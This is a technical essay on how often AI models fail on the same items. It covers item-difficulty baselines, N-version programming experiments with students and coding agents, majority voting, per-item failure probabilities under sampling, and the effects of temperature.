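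If two processes are equally reliable and their difficulties vary equally, a pair that mixes them is never less reliable on average than a pair from just one. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) therefore describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case. There is little evidence that the covariance can be negative in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from two programming experiments and found it was positive in one and negative in the other. The experiment with the negative correlation used planted errors, and Littlewood and colleagues call it rather contrived.

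People and language models differ more clearly in which problems are hard for them. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word puzzles on which all three human judgements were wrong. Conversely, in the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people succeeded with the word "loll" 83% of the time, while models missed it 98% of the time. Human and model difficulty still overlap, since models in the Dutch study generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved.

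### Estimating difficulty from test results

Nobody can run a whole population of possible models to find θ(x), so analysts estimate difficulty from the models they have. The usual tool is *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that gives each item a difficulty and each model an ability. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, set out its simplest form, the Rasch model, which amounts to:

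ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the probability that the model gets the item right. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% when ability is 2 units higher, and 12% when ability is 2 units lower. A common extension gives each item a *discrimination*, which is higher for items that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply.

To use this as a chance baseline, an analyst assumes that models succeed or fail independently once their abilities and the item's difficulty are fixed. The analyst then predicts the co-failure rate by multiplying the two models' failure probabilities on each item and averaging the products across items. The simpler baseline misses the effect of difficulty because it multiplies the two models' average failure rates.

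The analyst then scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and subtracts the predicted probability to get the *residual*. If two models' residuals are positively correlated, the models succeed and fail together more than ability and difficulty predict.

A single ability score implies that the better of two models is more likely to succeed on every item, which is often untrue. Luo and colleagues compared two models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, whose scores differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761. OpenBuddy was better at questions about adjective order, and Smaug was better at a kind of logical deduction. Two models with the same strengths would therefore have correlated residuals, and the analyst would have to decide whether that counts as the kind of similarity being studied.

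### What happened to the leaderboard results

Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues measured similarity between models using baselines that left out item difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) added it, comparing four baselines on 72 models from HELM and 451 from the Hugging Face leaderboard. Two baselines came from the earlier studies. The third was an item response model with the same difficulty for every item, and the fourth let difficulty vary.

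The first three baselines left strong positive correlations between models. The fourth left much weaker ones, and some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative. In the main analysis, Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the baseline could also account for wrong options that models tend to choose. The results changed little when they used whole questions instead.

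The fitting itself accounts for much of the reduction, so we can't conclude from it that the models are nearly independent. Each item's difficulty is a free parameter, and fitting it makes the predicted number of successes on that item roughly match the actual number. Results above and below the prediction then nearly cancel on every item. For m models, this forces the residual correlations to average about −1 / (m − 1), or −0.01 for 72 models, however alike the models are.

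In an extreme case, an analyst might estimate difficulty from just two models, which are equally accurate and disagree on only 2 of 1,000 items. The other 998 items look either very easy or very hard, so the fit treats their results as certain. It gives each model a 50% chance of success on the two disagreements. The residual correlation is then −1, although the models' results are almost identical. A low average correlation after this kind of fitting is therefore weak evidence of independence, and differences in correlation between pairs of models are more informative.

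Jo and colleagues showed a similar problem by changing which models they used to estimate difficulty. When they used only OpenAI models, the residual correlations between those models looked like noise. As they added models from other developers, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared.

They repeated the test with 57 small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, and the others were logistic regressions and neural networks. With forests alone, many items appeared either very easy or very hard, and the forests seemed uncorrelated, because the fit had treated items that were hard for forests as hard in general. Adding the other models, and then 25 artificial ones with randomly placed errors, raised the measured correlation between the forests, although the forests had not changed.

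The HELM result therefore has two possible explanations. The models may share few errors beyond those that difficulty explains, or they may be so alike that their shared weaknesses look like difficulty in the fit. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which is right. Weaknesses are hardest to separate from difficulty when an analyst estimates difficulty from one model. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out that the errors then also depend on that model's particular weaknesses and biases.

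### A baseline that explains everything

Adding hidden factors to a baseline can only improve its best fit to the data. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any set of right and wrong answers, some baseline makes the models look perfectly independent.

The proof is short. Give each item a hidden type, which is simply the list of models that fail on it. Once the type is known, every model's result is certain, and results that are certain are independent, because learning one of them adds no information about the others. For the four-cell table, the types would be:

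| Hidden type | Items | Probability that A fails | Probability that B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A fails | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B fails | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither fails | 860 | 0 | 0 |

Within each row, the probability that both fail is the product of the two failure probabilities, so the phi of 0.39 disappears. But the types only restate the results and cannot be used to predict what will happen on a new item. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved an equivalent theorem about common causes and warned that such an artificial hidden variable has little scientific interest.

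Realistic baselines can come close to this extreme. When Jo and colleagues gave each model more kinds of ability in their baseline, up to 64, the residual correlations shrank towards zero on both leaderboards. We therefore can't choose a baseline by how closely it fits the data.

Testing each baseline's predictions on results left out of the fitting would reject the hidden types above, but it would not settle which baseline to use, because a factor can predict well and still be the likeness that the analyst wants to measure. The Hugging Face data may contain an example. With two kinds of ability, the models formed two clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy. The clusters matched the models' contributors and families more closely than they matched specialities such as mathematics and reading. Jo and colleagues had first suspected specialities, but scores on different types of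 question did not support this.

Including this second ability in the baseline would count family resemblance as part of chance. Jo and colleagues therefore reject that baseline for this purpose and conclude that the Hugging Face models share some errors beyond what difficulty explains. On HELM, the two abilities collapsed into one that closely followed overall accuracy, so the question remained open.

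Choosing a baseline requires deciding which shared influences count as expected. Someone studying the effects of training data might count item difficulty as expected, but not a habit that two models learned from the same data. Jo and colleagues recommend justifying the choice on theoretical grounds, repeating the analysis with other reasonable baselines, and investigating any disagreement between the results. A single residual correlation is hard to interpret without the baseline and the set of models used to compute it.

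### Raw and residual dependence

Someone who relies on a backup needs the raw co-failure rate, because every joint failure affects them, whatever its cause. In the example with 10% hard items, the backup fails on 43% of the items it receives, even though the residual correlation is zero once difficulty is accounted for. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) takes a similar view, treating disagreement as useful when it ensures that at least one model is right.

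Someone asking whether shared training makes models alike needs to measure the dependence that remains after accounting for difficulty. Difficulty alone can produce a phi of 0.39, so a raw phi of that size is poor evidence that shared training has this effect.

This distinction resolves part of the dispute. Two models can fail together seven times as often as the product of their failure rates implies and still have no residual correlation, so frequent joint failure does not contradict Jo and colleagues' finding. Their finding also does not make a backup model safer, because it does not change how often both models fail.

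The raw rate is also limited because it applies only to a particular mixture of items. If hard items made up 20% of the items met in use, rather than 10% as in the test, the co-failure rate would double from 2.5% to 5.0%. Evaluators can allow for this by reporting separate rates for easier and harder items, which users can then reweight. Reweighting does not require knowing why the hard items are hard. The cause matters more to someone deciding whether to pay for a new model with different training, since no backup will help with items that every model fails. Testing each candidate on the same items is enough to choose among existing models.

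The question about shared training is harder to settle, because shared training can make items difficult. If every developer's training data covers a subject poorly, questions about it will be hard for every model. Eckhardt and Lee's θ describes the population that produced the versions, so it includes the effects of anything that population has in common. Subtracting difficulty estimated from AI models therefore removes some of the effect the researcher wants to measure. The researcher can use the remainder to tell whether some models are more alike than others, but not how alike they all are.

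Measuring difficulty with people avoids this problem but misses items that are hard only for machines. Difficulty measured with models captures those items, but it also includes weaknesses that come from shared training. One would therefore expect model difficulty to explain more of the correlation between models. Kohli found that disagreement among people explained only a small part of the correlation between nine AI judges. In a separate study on HELM, which used different tasks, difficulty estimated from models accounted for most of the correlation. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) similarly found that when models estimated how hard questions were for students, they agreed with one another more than with the real difficulties. The amount of dependence due to shared training probably lies between what the two approaches suggest.

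People can sometimes recognise what is hard for machines. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) found that all the networks in the study correctly classified the same 46.0% of a standard set of ImageNet photographs and failed on the same 11.5%, not counting label errors. People could predict which of these two groups an image belonged to with 81.4% accuracy. This suggests that much of the networks' shared failure came from visible properties of the images, though it does not rule out an effect of shared training.

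The direction of an error can provide more evidence than a record of right and wrong. A lack of information could explain large errors, but would not by itself make different models err in the same direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models questions whose numerical answers can only be estimated. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed that trend, different models' errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

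They caution that this does not identify the cause. Similar training text, how the questions were constructed, or mistakes in the answer key could each produce it. They flagged possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answers, too few to explain most of the shared error. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than other models, so any effect of shared training in this test was probably not specific to families.

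Comparing different pairs of models on the same items gives firmer evidence, because difficulty that affects all models equally cannot explain why some pairs are more alike. Gorbett and colleagues found that phi was higher within families than between them even when the two kinds of pair were equally accurate, so family membership seems to matter beyond item difficulty. But the comparison cannot measure the effect of anything that all the developers share, such as the same web text, because every pair has it.

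## Programs written by AI and checked by tests

A language model's randomness means it might write different code on a second attempt, but a finished program will normally treat the same input the same way every time. An evaluator can therefore run the program on a million inputs and compare each output with that of a trusted reference program. Each input is an item, and any difference from the reference is a failure. Programs written by people provide a baseline, because researchers studying *N-version programming* tested separately written programs this way long before language models existed. N-version programming runs several programs written to one specification and takes a majority vote on the output.

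### Twenty-seven human programs

In the best-known experiment, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

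Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

Their test of independence counts K, the number of inputs on which at least two programs fail. Multiplying the programs' success rates gives the probability that none fails on an input, and a similar sum gives the probability that exactly one fails. The remainder, P, is the probability that two or more fail. For n inputs, the test statistic is:

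z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives an expected count (nP) of 127 joint failures if the programs failed independently. The actual count was 1,255, about ten times as many. The z value was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the overlap came from programmers making the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the comparison uses six significant digits. This mistake made programs fail together on only eight inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that apparently different mistakes could also cause failures on the same inputs, because some inputs cause difficulty in several parts of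 the calculation. Counting only identical faults would therefore have underestimated the dependence.

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis, objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the rival experiments had not tested independence, while a NASA study of 20 programs had tested and rejected it. They also stressed that they had concluded only that independence did not hold for their problem, not that running several versions is useless.

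### The same specification given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), and asked each for one program. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced programs that passed all 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other 21 produced no program or one that crashed immediately.

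Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, 115.36 inputs would be expected to have two or more failures, but 429 did (z = 29.20).

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether certain sets of three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs sometimes reported that the points did not fit when they did.

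The published totals match exactly a pattern in which 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others shared ten different failures, for a total of 429. The 18 must include programs in every language, because there were 419 shared failures within each of Pascal, Python and Rust. The Rust programs failed only on the two circle conditions, so the shared mistake was in handling those conditions. Changing the language did not protect against this mistake, and programs from different agent systems also often failed on exactly the same inputs.

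The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. But the agents' ratio is low mainly because one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for most of the expected joint failures. Without it, the expected count drops to about 31 while the actual count stays at 429, and the ratio rises to about 14.

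Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems wrong for the circle mistake, since the specified condition is plainly whether the points can lie within or on a circle. The explanation better fits two other conditions, both about angles. The specification allows programmers to measure an angle in either direction, but with limited precision the two methods can give different results in borderline cases. The reference program used one method, so programs that used the other could fail even though they followed the specification.

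### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. A group failed on an input if at least two of its members did. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is a useful engineering strategy despite the correlated failures.

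For comparison, *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives the same averages for the human programs in Knight and Leveson's data, with and without the least reliable program. The last row of the table follows from the pattern of shared failures described above.

| Programs | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, vote of three | Reduction |
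|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 human programs | 698 | 37 | 19-fold |
| Human, without the worst | 354 | 32 | 11-fold |
| All 48 agent programs | 387 | 131 | 3-fold |
| Agent, without the worst | 173 | 123 | 1.4-fold |

On average, the agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', but voting groups of three were less reliable than the students' groups. The two experiments may have drawn their random inputs differently, so the absolute numbers are only roughly comparable. Different inputs are less likely to explain why voting helped the students' programs more.

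Voting helped mainly because the agents' other programs outvoted the one very poor program. It could do little about the circle mistake, because a group fails on all 419 inputs whenever two of its members make that mistake. 5,406 groups fail this way, and another 46 fail because they contain both of the programs that share ten failures. The remaining 11,844 groups never failed, the same number that Ron and colleagues report.

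More testing would have removed the poor program without voting. A program that fails on about 1% of inputs has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests, but almost no chance of passing 2,000. Voting would still have helped a user who picked programs at random, since 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

### Measuring many programs on few tests

With a single specification, one tempting mistake can produce a striking result. Nogueira and colleagues instead used 224 programming-contest problems as specifications. Twelve models wrote five programs for each combination of problem, language and prompting strategy, with five languages and three strategies. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and, on average, 20.6 tests of edge cases such as the largest allowed input.

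For two programs that fail F_i and F_j of T tests, the z-score is the excess of shared failures over the expected F_i F_j / T, divided by its standard deviation:

z = (shared failures − F_i F_j / T) / √(F_i F_j (T − F_i)(T − F_j) / (T²(T − 1)))

Suppose one program fails four of ten tests and another fails three, all of them among the first program's four. The expected overlap is 4 × 3 / 10 = 1.2 and the standard deviation is √0.56, or 0.75. The z-score is (3 − 1.2) / 0.75 = 2.4. The highest possible z-score with ten tests is 3, which occurs when two programs fail exactly the same tests.

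The average z-score on ordinary tests was 2.04, which is high for so few tests. Since z equals phi × √(T − 1), this corresponds to a phi of roughly 0.68. The average covers only pairs in which both programs failed at least one test, because z is undefined for a program that passes every test. It therefore measures how much the failures of faulty programs overlap, not how often a randomly chosen backup would fail.

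On edge cases the average z rose to 3.39, and Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more aligned under harder conditions. But there were about twice as many edge-case tests, which raises z even if phi stays the same. A phi of 0.68 would give a z of about 3.0 on 20.6 tests, so the larger number of tests may explain most of the rise.

Their second measure, *redundancy effectiveness*, is the share of the gain available under independence that a majority vote achieves. Here reliability means the proportion of cases in which a program, or a vote, passes every test for a problem:

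effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − members' average reliability) / (reliability of the vote if independent − members' average reliability)

Suppose each of three programs fails one of ten tests. If failures were independent, a majority vote would pass a given test with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, and would pass all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or 0.75. No program passes all ten alone, so the available gain is 0.75. If the majority vote passes every test in 30 of 100 such groups, the actual gain is 0.30 and effectiveness is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40.

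In the experiment, average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. Effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so groups of five came hardly any closer than groups of three to the reliability that independent failures would have allowed. The table separates groups whose members had the same model, language or prompting strategy from groups that mixed them.

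| What varies | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped less, and asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution made little difference. The choice of models also mattered. With GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures were the least correlated, effectiveness reached 0.59 for three programs and 0.69 for five.

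Effectiveness compares a group's vote with the group's average member, so a highly effective group may still not be the best choice. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the best pairing of models reached 0.97.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same underlying fault. The problem required working out how values on a grid were connected, and these programs used overall quantities, such as the grid's size, instead of the actual layout. Programs with the same fault can therefore fail different tests. Brilliant and colleagues found that the reverse also happens, since different faults can cause failures on the same inputs.

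### How far the results generalise

Ron and colleagues used one specification, so their result depends heavily on whether it contains something like the circle problem. They also collected only one program from each combination, so it is unclear whether an agent would make the same mistake on a second attempt. According to Shape of Code, people often bring up the role of a shared specification in causing common mistakes, but no known published study tests it.

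Contest problems are varied, but they are short, self-contained and precisely specified. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes them a best case for independence, since real projects add ambiguity that could mislead every programmer. This is plausible but untested. But a short problem may have one standard solution, while a larger component allows more designs that fail differently. The choice of problems also matters, since the researchers removed 824 as too hard for the models and 342 as too easy.

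Both experiments also base the expected overlap on overall failure rates, as if every input were equally hard. Differences in difficulty would produce shared failures anyway, for the reasons Eckhardt and Lee gave. Nogueira and colleagues separate ordinary tests from edge cases to reduce this problem, but difficulty can still vary within each group. In the agents' experiment, 18 of 48 programs failed on each of the 419 inputs and hardly any failed elsewhere, so one could equally describe those inputs as very hard for agents.

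In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of each test directly. They used only three contest specifications but collected hundreds or thousands of programs for each, enough to estimate how often programs fail each test. The human programs came from an archive that predates language models.

They report how many times lower the failure rate of a pair is than that of a single program, which is 1 divided by the conditional failure probability. One specification, called 3n+1, concerns the length of a number sequence. After they had discarded the less reliable programs until the average failure rate was one in 10,000, the conditional failure probabilities were:

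| Pair | Probability that the second fails, given that the first fails |
|---|---|
| Two human programs | 0.59% |
| Two AI programs | 0.030% |
| One human and one AI program | 0.016% |
| Independent programs | 0.010% |

These percentages are tiny because most of the remaining programs never failed, so a few faulty ones determine the result. In some comparisons on this specification, mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, a rare case of negative dependence. Part of the explanation is that on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of the human programs failed, but only about 2.5% of the commercial models' programs did.

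The advantage carried over only partly to another specification, for programs that check whether one number divides the factorial of another. At an average failure rate of one in 100,000, a pair with one human program and one AI program had a conditional failure probability of 0.25%, compared with 0.47% for two human programs and 0.84% for two AI programs. Even the mixed pair's figure was far above the 0.001% expected if the programs failed independently.

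Better models will make this kind of experiment harder to run. All 11 programs that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote for the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment passed all one million tests, so they provide no evidence about whether their failures would coincide.

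## Sampling randomness

A language model may fail on an item on one draw and succeed on the next, so we need to replace "A fails on x" with a *per-item failure probability*, p_A(x), the probability that a fresh draw from model A fails on item x. This probability is always 0 or 1 for an ordinary program, but can be anything in between for a language model. The failure rate p_A is the average of p_A(x) over all items.

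### Two senses of independence

Separate calls to a language model are normally independent *given the item*. Each call samples its own text, so if we already know p_A(x), the result of one call doesn't help us predict the next. The same calls can still be strongly dependent *across items*, because some items are harder for A than others.

Suppose A fails with probability 0.6 on 20% of items and never fails on the rest, so its failure rate is 12%. Two calls to A both fail on 0.20 × 0.6², or 7.2%, of items, whereas both would fail on only 0.12², or 1.44%, if their failures were independent across items. The actual rate is higher because a failure on the first call means the item is one of the 20% on which the second call fails 60% of the time. Patel and colleagues' calculation that a vote among five agents is almost never wrong requires failures to be independent across items, but different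 random seeds make them independent only given the item.

For two different models, Littlewood and Miller's formula applies, with per-item failure probabilities in place of their difficulty functions:

p_AB − p_A × p_B = covariance of p_A(x) and p_B(x)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the law of total covariance to split the covariance of two records into the covariance of their item averages and the average covariance within items. The second part is zero because the draws are independent given the item, so the covariance of the records equals the covariance of their item averages. For two calls to the same model A, this is the variance of p_A(x), as in Eckhardt and Lee's result for two programs.

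Repeated calls on the same item can also fail to be independent. Two calls with the same random seed may return the same text, and a provider may return a stored answer instead of generating a new one. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues avoided commercial services partly for this reason in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025).

### A ceiling on the measured correlation

Suppose model B has exactly the same per-item failure probabilities as A, so that the two models have trouble with the same items to the same degree. Their phi, measured from one draw each, is (0.072 − 0.0144) / (0.12 × 0.88) = 0.0576 / 0.1056, or 0.545. That looks like moderate similarity, but A compared with a fresh draw of itself also scores 0.545. This *self-correlation* is:

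r_A = variance of p_A(x) / (p_A × (1 − p_A))

Random sampling keeps the self-correlation below 1, and it also limits the phi between two models, which cannot exceed √(r_A × r_B). Dividing by that ceiling removes the effect of sampling:

correlation of p_A(x) and p_B(x) = phi / √(r_A × r_B)

In the example this is 0.545 / 0.545 = 1. The psychologist Charles Spearman published this kind of correction in 1904.

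The correction can be large. Wang found that a particular beta distribution fits the variation in success probabilities across questions well for many tests. That distribution implies a self-correlation of 0.5, whatever the model's accuracy. If the models in the earlier four-cell table had self-correlations of 0.5, their phi of 0.39 would mean a correlation of 0.78 between their per-item failure probabilities. Better models tended to have more probabilities near 0 and 1, which would raise the ceiling.

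Someone who calls models A and B once each still needs the uncorrected phi between them, because it describes the failures they will see. They can compare it with A's self-correlation. If the two are equal and B has the same failure rate as A, then B is no better as a backup than a second call to A.

Estimating the self-correlation requires at least two draws per item. With more draws, a natural shortcut is to take the variance, across items, of the share of draws that failed. That variance is too high because it includes chance variation in the draws as well as real differences between items. In the example, with five draws per item, the shortcut would give a self-correlation of about 0.64, and the corrected correlation would be 0.86 instead of 1.

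The remedy is to multiply only different draws together. If s of K draws fail on an item, an unbiased estimate of p_A(x)² is:

s × (s − 1) / (K × (K − 1))

In one of Wang's tests, with five draws per question, leaving out an equivalent correction produced errors of about 70% in the estimated variation between questions. Adding questions did not help, because the bias is present on every question.

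The corrected correlation is unreliable when the self-correlations are small. If both are 0.1, the correction multiplies phi, and any error in it, by ten. For example, a phi of 0.05 measured on 1,000 items has a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.11. The corrected value is 0.5, with an interval of about −0.1 to 1.1, without accounting for uncertainty in the self-correlations. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which uses the same correction to compare models' internal representations, always reports the raw value beside the corrected one. It treats a corrected value above 1 as a sign that the assumptions have failed, though noise alone can produce such a value when the self-correlations are small.

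Dividing by the self-correlations also assumes that the random errors in the two records are unrelated. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gives a counterexample where two scores computed from the same training run had errors that correlated at 0.28. The division can't remove this correlation, so the two scores should come from different runs.

### Voting and retrying

Many systems call a model several times and combine the answers, which changes how often two models fail together. Suppose the items in the example are yes-or-no questions and each model takes a majority vote over many draws. On the troublesome 20% of items, 60% of each model's draws are wrong, so both models are almost certain to fail on each of those items.

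A system can also retry until a checker accepts an answer, as when a proof checker tests a proof. With a perfect checker and ten draws, a model fails on a troublesome item only if all ten draws fail, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%.

| How each model answers | Failure rate of each | Both fail | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 12% | 7.2% | 0.545 |
| Majority of 11 draws | 15.1% | 11.4% | 0.71 |
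| Majority of very many draws | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Ten draws and a perfect checker | 0.12% | 0.0007% | 0.005 |

The models and their per-item failure probabilities are the same in every row, so phi depends on how the two models are used as well as on the models themselves. An evaluator should therefore test the procedure that people will use. The ratio to independence is 5 in every row because all the failures fall on the same fifth of the items.

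Voting would have helped if the probability of failure on those items had been 0.4 instead of 0.6, since the right answer would then win. It can also help at 0.6 on questions with many possible answers, because a right answer that appears in 40% of draws can still be the most common if the wrong answers are scattered.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that when small language models answered hard science problems, a vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on most of the problems tested.

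Step-by-step reasoning may make a model's errors more likely to match across samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 samples from models with reasoning mode on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers from the same model were more likely to match with reasoning on. Matching errors give a wrong answer a better chance of winning a vote among the samples.

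### How much repeated calls have in common

The largest test of repeated calls comes from Fortuna and Bertalanič, whose 15 models estimated quantities that nobody can look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. Teams of 2 to 30 copies of one model answered separately, and the researchers averaged each team's answers on a logarithmic scale. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into three parts:

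error = model's overall bias + model's extra error on the item + residual of the draw

The residuals of teammates were almost uncorrelated, at −0.010 to +0.032, so the draws were independent given the item. But for the median model, the extra error on the item accounted for 90.6% of the variance in error. Every draw on an item shares this extra error, so averaging can cancel only the residuals. Teams of thirty therefore had a median of 1.7% less error than a single agent, and at most 5.4% less. If each draw had been equally likely to err upwards or downwards, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

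Thirty draws from one model were equivalent to only 1.10 independent draws under the effective-votes formula, with the correlation between draws replacing mean phi. Thirty draws from thirty different models would be equivalent to 1.65, since draws from different models correlated at 0.591. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams drawn from each model alone. However, no mixture was significantly better than a team drawn only from the most accurate model.

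More disagreement between draws did not make averaging more useful. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models more than quadrupled the spread of answers within a team but changed team error by about 1% at most. Letting agents see and revise each other's answers reduced the spread by 93% and left the error shared by all draws on an item almost unchanged.

These were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and no extended reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently. The one clear exception was gpt-oss-20b guessing the number of objects in containers, where the item accounted for only 19% of the variance and a team of thirty reduced error by 21.7%. That test had only 15 questions, but the result is what the split predicts when most of the error varies from draw to draw.

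Yes-or-no judgements have a similar problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated each item ten times at a temperature of 0.7. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt. For the most correlated model under the standard prompt, the formula implies that ten more ratings would add the equivalent of less than 0.01 of an independent rating.

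Repeated ratings can make a model look more accurate than it is. Zhang and Martinez applied a variant of the Dawid–Skene method to each model's repeated ratings. The method assumes that ratings are independent once the true label is fixed, so it counts consistent answers as accurate. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never included the value calculated from human labels.

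Larger models can be more consistent still. Pinhanez and colleagues asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answer at least nine times on 96% of questions. It was consistently wrong on 17% of questions, and these accounted for most of its errors. Llama 3 8B was that consistent on only about a quarter of questions. The models had to give an answer letter before any explanation, which left less room for variation than reasoning first would have.

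For stronger models, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that taking the majority of five GPT-5 answers corrected only 18 of 1,037 first answers on a law-school admission test and made no correct answer wrong. It describes the remaining errors of such models as deterministic, which is a little too strong because those 18 errors varied between draws.

### What temperature zero hides

Setting the temperature to zero seems to remove the problem, because the model then gives nearly the same answer every time. A language model gives a score to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Sampling turns the scores into probabilities, and a lower temperature gives more of the probability to the highest-scoring token. In an example from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), the highest-scoring of four tokens has a probability of 45% at temperature 2, 64% at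 1 and 87% at 0.5. At zero, the model takes the highest-scoring token.

Testing at temperature zero hides the per-item failure probabilities. Suppose A fails with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 on the same 20% of items, and neither fails on the rest. All the items are yes-or-no questions that the models answer with a single token. At temperature 1, A and B fail together on 4.8% of items and have a phi of 0.44. At temperature zero, each model always gives its more likely answer, so A fails on all of the shared 20% and B on none. B looks like a perfect backup, though at temperature 1 it fails on 40% of the items that A gets wrong. A test at temperature zero therefore measures the risk of joint failure only for people who also use the models at temperature zero.

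*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a related warning from Evan Miller, who has written on the statistics of model evaluation, that lowering the temperature may turn variation between draws into variation between items, which averaging more draws cannot reduce. In Miller's true-or-false example, the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, each probability moves to the nearer end and the variance rises to 1/4. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total variation stayed about the same, but most of it was between items at a temperature of 0.2 and between draws at 0.8.

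With longer answers, temperature zero may not give the model's most common answer, because taking the likeliest token at each step can lead to a conclusion that most sampled answers would not reach.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical results either. Because of rounding, the order in which numbers are added can slightly change their total, and that order can vary with the number of requests a server processes together. Willison, a software developer, quotes a finding from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that changing server load is the main reason results vary. According to Didenko and colleagues, the lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. When it used software whose calculations do not depend on the number of requests, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

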